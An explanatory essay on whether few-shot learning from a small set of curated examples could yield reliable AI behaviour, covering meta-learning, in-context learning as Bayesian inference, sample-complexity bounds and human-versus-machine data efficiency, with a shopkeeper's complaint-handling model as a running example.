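# Few-shot generalisation as a route to reliable learned behaviour

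## What few-shot learning is and why it might make AI behaviour more reliable

Few-shot generalisation means performing well on new cases of a task after seeing only a handful of examples. Suppose the owner of an online shop gives a language model five customer complaints that her staff handled well, along with their replies, and asks it to answer a sixth. She gives it no written rules, so the model has to work out from the examples that a late parcel calls for an apology and a tracking link, that a broken kettle calls for a refund, and that a customer who mentions a burn should go straight to a manager. If none of the five complaints involves an injury, the model has to get that last rule from something other than the examples.

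Few-shot learning is convenient, but the larger hope is that a few excellent examples, chosen and checked by people, could replace training dominated by poor-quality bulk data and so produce behaviour that people can rely on. Reliability here means a low rate of failure across the situations that come up in use, including the rare ones. A model can have an excellent average score and still be unreliable, for example if it handles 99 complaints in 100 well but tells the hundredth customer to keep using a sparking kettle. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts concluded that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

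### How a model learns from examples

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Engineers train the network by feeding it data, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to make the mistakes smaller, rather than by writing its rules by hand.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a vast body of general text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as a few thousand complaints paired with replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring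 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training at his company, Anthropic, where it teaches models to write code, solve science problems, and be honest and helpful assistants.

In-context learning, which the shopkeeper used, does not change the model's weights. The model continues the pattern of the examples in the prompt, but does not carry that pattern into a new conversation without them. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compared the two kinds of learning in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of what the model was trained on, while the contents of the prompt are more like working memory.

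Researchers usually measure few-shot learning with the N-way, K-shot task. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which the learner gets K labelled examples of each of N classes that were absent from its training, and has to sort new items into those classes. If the shopkeeper shows a model two complaints about late parcels, two about faulty goods and two about billing, and asks which kind the next one is, she has set a 3-way, 2-shot task. A model that guesses will be right a third of the time. Results from these tests carry over only loosely to her original problem, because writing a good reply, unlike sorting complaints, has no single right answer and no known score for guessing.

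### From single images to prompts

The early work was in computer vision, where a program typically needed hundreds or thousands of pictures to learn one category of object. Li, Fergus and Perona reduced this to between one and five pictures in *A Bayesian approach to unsupervised one-shot learning of object categories* (2003), and tested the idea on 101 categories in *One-shot learning of object categories* (2006). Their program started with general knowledge from categories it had learned earlier, even unrelated ones, and used the new pictures to adjust that knowledge. A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it sees the examples, and every later method of few-shot learning has also needed one.

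In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Its five tasks were to recognise a new character from a single drawing, break the character into pen strokes, draw new versions of it, invent more characters for an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent characters with no alphabet as a guide. On the recognition task, people choosing among 20 characters from one alphabet had an error rate of 4.5%. The researchers' program, which represents a character as a small procedure for drawing it, had an error rate of 3.3%.

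*The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by Lake and colleagues, shows that few-shot scores can depend heavily on the version of the task and the practice data. Other groups had mostly used an easier version of the recognition task, with characters from different alphabets and about 4,800 practice characters, many of them rotated copies. On that version, a neural network called a prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0%. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task, with 964 practice characters, its error rate was 13.7%. With five alphabets to practise on, which they thought closer to a person's experience, its error rate was 30.1%, compared with 4.2% for the drawing program. The network did learn each new character from one example, but only after long practice on other characters. No new algorithm had attempted all five tasks, and Lake and colleagues judged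 recent methods "still far from human-like concept learning".

This kind of practice is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it treats whole tasks as training examples. In each round, Vinyals and colleagues drew a few classes, say cats and dogs, showed the network a few labelled pictures, and scored it on other pictures from the same classes. The next round used different classes. Their principle was that training conditions must match test conditions, and they warned that the method fails when new tasks differ too much from the practised ones. They illustrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Using features from an ordinary image classifier, they got 87.6% of 5-way, 1-shot questions right when the unseen classes were chosen at random. When they removed every kind of dog from training and then tested on dogs, the same approach got 59.8%, though part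 of that drop must come from dogs looking alike.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a meta-learning method that searches for initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few small updates. Each round begins with the current weights θ and a practice task with K examples. The algorithm takes a trial step that lowers the error L on those examples, which gives the adapted weights θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm then measures the error of θ′ on fresh examples of the same task, and changes θ so that this later error would have been smaller. In one demonstration, the tasks were sine waves of varying height and phase. The network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points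 lay in one half of the range, it could still predict the other half, because it had learned from the practice tasks that the curves repeat. A network pretrained on the same waves in the ordinary way failed at this. On 5-way, 1-shot tests, where guessing gives 20%, MAML reached 98.7% with Omniglot characters but only 48.7% with small photographs.

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, could pick up a task from its prompt without anyone having set up practice rounds. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pretrained it on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, in which small tasks sometimes recur within a single passage. They then typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples of a task and changed no weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with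 several, which beat the best fine-tuned system of the day. On Natural Questions, another question set, it scored 29.9%, compared with 44.5% for the best fine-tuned system.

A third test, LAMBADA, gives a better idea of what the examples did. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several that showed the format. The drop with one example may have occurred because it takes more than one to make the pattern recognisable. Most of what GPT-3 needed for this task was already in its weights, and the examples showed what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given such examples learns a new task or recognises one it met in training.

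They also gave an early version of the argument that few-shot learning might make behaviour more reliable. When a large model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, it can learn accidental patterns in that set and do better on a benchmark than on the task the benchmark is meant to measure. Giving the model a few examples in a prompt, without changing its weights, leaves less opportunity for this.

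### The complaint about bulk data

If the ability comes from pretraining, the quality of the pretraining text should matter. Karpathy told Patel that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining set is "total garbage", full of stock tickers, symbols and slop, and nothing like a *Wall Street Journal* article. He thinks models have to be so big partly because they compress all this text, and that most of that compression is memorisation.

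Different kinds of poor data cause different problems, though. Suppose the shopkeeper fine-tunes a model on her whole archive of old emails without choosing among them.

- **Wrong data** would include replies that give customers 14 days to return goods when the rule is 30. If such slips are scattered, the correct replies outnumber them. If the whole staff had the rule wrong, more emails from the same archive will not help.
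- **Irrelevant data**, such as newsletters and out-of-office notices, takes up computing power and room in the weights, and has little to do with complaints.
- **Redundant data** might be one stock apology, sent four thousand times. There is nothing the matter with the apology, but the model will lean towards it and see comparatively little of anything else.
- **Harmful data** can be accurate and well written. A polite email that talks a customer out of a refund she was owed is a true record of how the shop behaved, and a check for factual mistakes will pass it.

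Karpathy complained that the average training example is full of mistakes and nonsense, but he also supplied the main objection, which is that at scale "the noise washes away" and some signal remains. That is plausible for scattered errors, but it does not apply to errors that are all biased the same way, or to harmful examples, which are not noise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025). He argued that junk such as stock tickers would by now be easy to filter out, so if it is still there it must be useful. He admitted that he did not know enough to be sure, and the inference is weak, since a laboratory might leave junk in simply because removing it has not been a priority.

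Developers filter training data heavily. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, little more than 1%, by keeping pages that resembled high-quality writing and removing near-duplicates. They also showed the model their better sources more often than the rest. Choosing which examples to train on is called curation. The hope is that few-shot learning can, in a sense, take curation to its limit, with a set of examples so small that a person can read every one.

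### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the hope has four premises.

1. **Behaviour learned from bulk data inherits the faults of that data.** It would count against this if models trained on dirty data behaved as well as models trained on clean data, other things being equal.
2. **A capable learner can infer the intended behaviour from a few good examples.** It would count against this if models often matched every example and then followed some other rule on new cases.
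3. **People can supply such examples and keep bad ones out.** It would count against this if careful experts regularly let bad examples through, and if a few of those were enough to change what the model does.
4. **Behaviour learned this way holds up in use.** It would count against this if models that passed their tests went on to fail in rare or unfamiliar situations.

Nothing in the history of the field suggests that a few examples can replace bulk data altogether. MAML needed its practice tasks, and GPT-3 needed 300 billion tokens of training data. The argument is worth testing in a more modest form, in which bulk data supplies general ability and a small, clean set of examples determines how the model uses it. LIMA, a 2023 experiment, did this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a thousand chosen examples. This version is easier to believe, but its conclusion is weaker because whatever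 faults pretraining left in the weights are still there after fine-tuning.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that a few good examples may not convey what a person wants. Patel described how a friend, Andy Matuschak, tried to get models to write good flashcard questions. Matuschak tried examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and retrieval, but none of them produced cards that satisfied him. This evidence comes from one exacting user of 2025 models, on a task where quality is a matter of taste. A shopkeeper's idea of a good reply is also a matter of taste, so the same problem could arise there.

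Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, sees a much more general problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and wondered whether unreliable generalisation is why it is hard to get AI systems to learn human values and act on them. If so, a model that generalised from examples as people do would be safer as well as more useful. Sutskever said such questions can't be answered yet.

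Karpathy's forecast for call centres is the closest to the shopkeeper's case. He considered them unusually suitable for automation because the work is digital and the calls are much alike. Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the calls and pass the remaining 20% to people.

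## Prior knowledge: why a few examples can be enough

Suppose the shopkeeper wants a model to decide which complaints should go to a manager. She describes each complaint by four yes/no features: whether anyone was hurt, whether the order cost more than £100, whether the customer has complained before, and whether the parcel was late. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible kinds of complaint. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

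She then shows the model six complaints of different kinds, with the right answer for each. Each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so 1,024 still fit after the sixth. For any of the ten kinds she has not shown, 512 of these rules send the complaint to a manager and 512 do not. If all the rules were equally likely to begin with, her six examples provide no information about a seventh kind. Even fifteen examples would leave two rules, with opposite answers for the last kind.

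A learner can only get past this with a prior that gives some rules a higher probability than others. More generally, under the no-free-lunch theorem, as Rezaee (2026) explains it in *The Illusion of Replacement*, no learning method can beat all others across all possible tasks without assumptions about where the data came from. Engineers can build such assumptions into a network's design, as in a convolutional network, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. A network can also learn assumptions through training. TabPFN, a model for tables of data, gets most of its assumptions from training on many synthetic tasks.

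### The number game

Tenenbaum, who helped make Omniglot, studied people's priors with a number game. A computer program accepts or rejects numbers according to a simple concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers and guesses which others the program would accept. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) summarise the guesses of 20 people. After seeing only 60, people made scattered guesses. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they settled on multiples of ten, and after 60, 52, 57 and 55, they chose numbers near 50 to 60.

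The numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit both "even numbers" and "multiples of ten", but "multiples of ten" is the better guess. Suppose the program picks its examples at random from the numbers up to 100 that fit its concept. There are 10 multiples of ten, so the probability of getting these four in this order is (1/10)⁴. There are 50 even numbers, which makes the probability (1/50)⁴. "Multiples of ten" makes the examples 5⁴ = 625 times more probable. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a course page, says it would be a "suspicious coincidence" for a program for even numbers to produce only multiples of ten. In general, a rule that covers |h| numbers gives n examples that fit it a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ, so the advantage of a smaller rule grows exponentially with the number of examples.

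Size can't be the whole story, though. The rule "10, 30, 60 or 80" covers just four numbers, and explains the examples about 39 times better than "multiples of ten" does. People ignore it because it is contrived, and this is the work of the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two considerations:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the prior. If a learner starts out thinking "multiples of ten" is 1,000 times as likely as that odd list, it will still prefer "multiples of ten" by about 26 to 1 after seeing the examples.

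To judge a new number, the learner averages the answers of all the rules, weighted by how probable each now is. If "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" are the only candidates and start out equally probable, "even numbers" still has a probability of 1 in 6 after the single example 60. The learner therefore gives 42 a 17% chance of a yes, which falls to 0.16% after four examples. People's guesses also start out uncertain and become firmer. A full version of the model in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) has 5,084 rules, including intervals, multiples and powers. It describes people's answers well but not completely, since a neural network first trained to imitate it and then trained further predicted them better.

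The factor of 625 also depends on how the examples were chosen. If a player had picked the four numbers and the program had only confirmed that each one fit, both rules would predict those answers equally well, so the ratio would be 1. How the shopkeeper chose her five complaints matters too. If she picked them from all the complaints her staff may settle alone, the lack of injuries is some evidence that staff may not settle injury complaints alone. If she took the top five from the pile, it suggests only that injury complaints are uncommon. A model with the wrong assumption about how she picked them can draw the wrong conclusion from good examples.

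### How many examples a guarantee takes

Four examples are enough in the number game if the learner's prior suits the task. A learner needs more examples to guarantee a good result whichever rule on a list H is the right one. Assume the right rule is in H. The learner sees m examples, drawn at random from the same mix of cases it will meet later, and adopts any rule in H that fits them all.

Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Since there are |H| rules on the list, the chance that any bad rule fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

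m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the shopkeeper wants to be 95% sure that the model will be wrong about at most 5% of complaints, so ε and δ are both 0.05. If she considers all 65,536 rules, she needs (11.09 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 282 examples. If a good prior cuts the list to 8 plausible rules, she needs (2.08 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 102.

That is still more than a few examples. The prior has ruled out all but 8 of the 65,536 rules but reduced the number of examples needed by less than two-thirds, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, and the whole sum is divided by the permitted error. Two rules may differ only on injuries, in which case she can tell them apart only by seeing a complaint that involves one. If 5% of complaints do, she would have to draw 59 at random for a 95% chance of getting at least one, whatever her prior. A good prior can favour the right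 rule from the start, but then she is relying on the prior being right, whereas the guarantee also covers the case in which it is wrong.

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer are often enough. If the 16 kinds of complaint were equally common, about 90 random draws would give her a 95% chance of seeing every kind, and once she had seen them all she would have nothing left to infer.

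She can use far fewer examples by choosing them herself. If she knows the eight rules, she can look for a complaint that four of them would send to a manager and four would not. The answer leaves four rules, a second such complaint leaves two, and a third leaves one. If suitable complaints exist, three examples can replace 102. This is probably the best mathematical case for a few excellent examples, but she has to know which rules the model is considering, and nobody has that list for a large language model.

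### What people bring to a new task

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed familiar cues from a game to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge. The player steers a small figure up ladders and past spikes and a hostile pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. Only the pictures changed between versions, while the layout and solution stayed the same.

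| What the pictures did | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Showed everything normally | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Replaced objects with plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Filled empty space with textures, to disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Swapped meanings, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, and made each look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
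| Hid the plain blocks among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Hid all these cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

In the normal version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players moved about almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 because so many players were giving up, so the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

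To check whether the changed pictures were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve the normal version, compared with about 3,000 for a person. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to it, because it had never had the knowledge that these changes stopped people from using. It took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which is designed on the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

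Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model gets most of its prior from pretraining. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that when a model learns from examples in a prompt, it is in effect inferring which of its pretraining tasks the examples come from.

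Most documents stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it has in front of it, and it can use the same skill on a prompt. When the prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then mentions Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The examples did not teach it where Curie was born. They made it more probable that this was a text about nationalities. In symbols,

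p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts that might lie behind the text. This is the same weighted average as in the number game, with concepts from pretraining in place of rules about numbers.

One difficulty is that prompts don't look much like documents. A prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which an ordinary biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that fits its pretraining data perfectly will still find the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the abrupt jumps between examples obscure. This is why longer examples help.

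They then tested the idea on an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens of text. Small transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer ones. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples did not help. Training on random text that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens did not produce the ability to learn from examples either, so the ability depended on the text being divided into concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended the Bayesian account to large language models in practical use.

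When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in different orders in the same experiment, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. This fits poorly with exact Bayesian learning, which gives the same answer in any order if the examples are independent.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a stricter test. A model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin, then invents more tosses itself. The invented tosses add no information about the coin, so the model's forecasts should, on average, stay the same. Most of the models they tested, which included GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mistral, roughly passed when inventing 25 tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Forecasts drifted more often when the models invented 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed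 on short texts about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and warned against relying on it where safety is at stake and the order of the data should not matter. They used only simple synthetic data, because they needed to know the right answer.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted that these results rule out exact Bayesian inference, and asked how much the departures from it worsen predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and compared their forecasts of the next one with the ideal Bayesian forecast. The models' forecasts were worse than the ideal by 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Their forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the plain frequencies of the symbols so far. The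 difference was largest after a few symbols, when plain frequencies assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Bayesian account is useless, but a weaker answer to the worry about reliability. A run of 256 symbols is much longer than a handful of examples. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers, the smaller Qwen model lost 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 bits after 100. The loss can also be small on average but large in a particular case. The shopkeeper could still get a bad result if she happens to put her five examples in a bad order, even if most orders would have worked.

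### How far a learned prior reaches

If in-context learning is at least roughly Bayesian, it should be fast for tasks like those in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. One is the gap between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, which shrinks with more pretraining. The other is the ideal predictor's own uncertainty, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce. Wakayama and Suzuki proved that uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains falls exponentially with the number of examples, if the types are distinct enough. When they trained a transformer on a mixture of straight-line and curved relationships, about three examples were often enough for it to identify the type, though it still had to learn the particular line or curve.

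For this reason they argue that tests with very few examples mainly measure whether a model can recognise a task. Their result also suggests that rare tasks need more examples. One term in their bound on the error starts at (1 − α)/α, where α is the true task type's share of pretraining. This is 1 for a type that makes up half the mixture and 999 for a type that makes up a thousandth. If each example halves the term, the rare type needs about ten more examples to reach the same value. All of this assumes that the new task comes from the same mixture as the pretraining tasks.

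The theory is less encouraging for tasks outside the mixture. An exact Bayesian learner gives zero probability to any task its prior leaves out, and no number of examples can raise it. Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning in their artificial language failed on concepts absent from pretraining. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much the same with mathematical functions. A transformer given an unfamiliar function behaved as though it were fitting the closest approximation it could from the functions it had trained on. The failure can be partial. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the predictions of 45 tiny networks were about ten times further from the exact Bayesian forecast in situations held out of training than they were overall, but still far better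 than random.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how wide a range of training tasks a transformer needs before it can generalise beyond them. Each task was to work out ten hidden coefficients that turned ten input numbers into one output. The coefficients formed a vector of fixed length, so every task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, with similar tasks close together. They trained 12 models, each on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, from 15 degrees up to 180 degrees (the whole sphere). They then tested the models on tasks from all over the sphere, with 50 examples in each prompt.

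Below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks from their own region and badly elsewhere. Above that angle, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks at the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135 degrees. Making the network deeper or changing the number of dimensions did not move the threshold.

At the threshold of 120 degrees, the training region covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so these models had trained on nearly the whole range of tasks before they could handle the rest. But models began to show some ability outside their region from about 45 degrees, when it covered less than 1% of the sphere. An exact Bayesian learner with the same training tasks could not have succeeded outside the region at all, so the transformers succeeded there because they were imperfectly Bayesian. Variety does not always help, however, and Goddard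 and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to everything in training.

Within the region they were trained on, the models with narrow training beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for such problems, when the prompt contained only a few examples. Training had already biased them towards answers in that region. The same bias made them fail elsewhere, even with 50 examples. If language models behave similarly, the shopkeeper's examples will work best where her policy is much like other shops' policies. She may need many more examples to convey a rule peculiar to her shop, or she may have to write the rule down.

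## Sample efficiency: how much data people and machines need

A language model can learn from the shopkeeper's five complaints because pretraining has already given it a suitable prior. Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so it depends on whether pretraining data is counted. The model needs five examples in its prompt on top of the trillions of tokens it was pretrained on. People also bring years of experience to a new task, but they seem to have learned from far less data. If machines could do the same, developers might not need bulk data.

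### Counting the words

Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour, and that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He called the difference close to a millionfold, but most of his range gives less than that. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Samuel Knoche, who took the other side in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists totals for large open models of about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

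Patel's rate is somewhat high for young children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, and *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. A lower count would widen the gap between people and machines.

Frank also found that children get better at learning words as they go along, while language models don't. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the simplest theory, a child starts to say a word after hearing it enough times. If each hearing counts equally, doubling a child's age doubles the odds that she says a given word. In Frank's model, the odds are proportional to age raised to the power κ. For the children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by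 at least 1,500. When he trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

Some of the children's acceleration may come from maturing brains, and some from using the words they know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, so it can't separate the two. GPT-2 is also an old, small model. But Frank notes that in-context learning, the few-shot ability closest to children's skill with new words, has usually appeared in language models only after vastly more data than any child receives.

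### The price of each further skill

A common explanation for why people need less data than machines is that evolution did our pretraining. Patel thinks the genome is far too small for that. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte of information, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably produced good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within each lifetime.

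His stronger argument is that models still need too much data to learn new skills after pretraining. Even if trillions of tokens only give a model what a newborn inherits, it should then need little data to learn the next skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and marking schemes, even for jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

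If this is right, it is bad news for the shopkeeper, who also starts with a pretrained model. But Patel's evidence is mostly job advertisements and the revenue of data companies, which show how much data laboratories buy, and that may be more than they need. On the other side, Knoche notes that a frontier model will often pick up a new notation from a single example and can use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once.

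Both could be right, because picking up a convention is easier than mastering a subject. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) illustrates the same distinction with the transformer. Today's models understand it well because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, and the original research paper alone would not have been enough. The shopkeeper's task is closer to picking up a convention, as long as the model already knows how to write a considerate reply.

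Patel doesn't think poor sample efficiency will stop AI from being profitable. A company can train a model on huge amounts of data for a common task and spread the cost over billions of uses. That doesn't work for tasks too rare or new for anyone to have prepared data, and a reliable system has to handle some of those.

### Is the comparison fair?

Driving is the most popular example. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Patel says that even if all 16 years of her earlier life count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Knoche's mileage figures give a wider range. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take about 3,500 times her waking hours over those 16 years, while Waymo's 200 million would take only about 70 times, not counting billions of simulated miles.

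Knoche thinks most such comparisons are unfair because they compare a person who has already learned a great deal with an untrained network. Dubey and colleagues' game players struggled once the pictures stopped making sense, which shows how much people rely on what they already know. Knoche adds that a car's computer can hold only a small model, which needs more data to make up for its size. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed weights.

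Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI alignment, answered in the comments. He agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a company's whole training set. He proposed a fairer comparison, in which any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in real cars. If that produced a good driver, he argued, somebody would have done it by now, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

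Knoche conceded that some ideas are still missing. He gave a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of an existing program, with about two years of varied driving, could learn to drive as well as a person, though he thought it would be much too big for a car. Nobody has tried this, so 60% is a guess, but Byrnes's version of the test is the right one because it allows the machine, like the person, to have earlier experience.

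Knoche and Patel also disagreed about how much data the senses provide. A child hears words while seeing, touching and moving, and Knoche tried to count this sensory data. He assumed the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, which by age 12 adds up to about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. If so, the child has had more data than the model. Patel's estimate for all the senses is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

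The estimates differ so much because most of what people see is repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a screen, who takes in a great many bits but very little new information. Knoche acknowledged that he had not removed all of this repetition. Byrnes raised the better objection that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, so if the quantity of data made people intelligent, losing vision should do enormous harm.

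Knoche's next explanation is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then practises using those predictions. One such program, Dreamer 4, learned to mine diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Another, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours' play on each. People still beat every program of this kind on nine of the other games, most of which reward long planning or careful exploration.

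Byrnes doubted that this makes the programs more like people. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still want to know that number even if the program had simulated all but 100 of the games internally. A person replaying a memory isn't taking in much else, so a human lifetime is too short for millions of extra rehearsals. He acknowledged that such tricks are useful to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data, like the shopkeeper.

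### What a bigger model would save

Knoche's last explanation is the brain's size. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Knoche uses a rumoured figure of 10 trillion weights for Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times as large. Patel replies that no increase in size could save enough data to explain the difference between people and models.

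Both rely on a formula from the 2022 work known as Chinchilla, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in how the original team had fitted it, and worked out new constants from 240 of the data points. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

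Here E is the loss that no model could avoid, the next term is the loss from having too small a model, and the last is the loss from having too little data. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget between size and data in the best possible way. A slight increase in N, with a matching cut in D, then leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

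αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α)B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears. The data term can rise to fill the space it leaves, and the smaller amount of data D′ that gives the same loss as before satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data with the original constants (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and 7.1 times less with the corrected ones (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), so Patel's "factor of ~10" was roughly right. A model only 15 times as large, which is Knoche's figure for the brain, would need 3.9 times less data, but the gap in text between people and models is a factor of at least 50,000.

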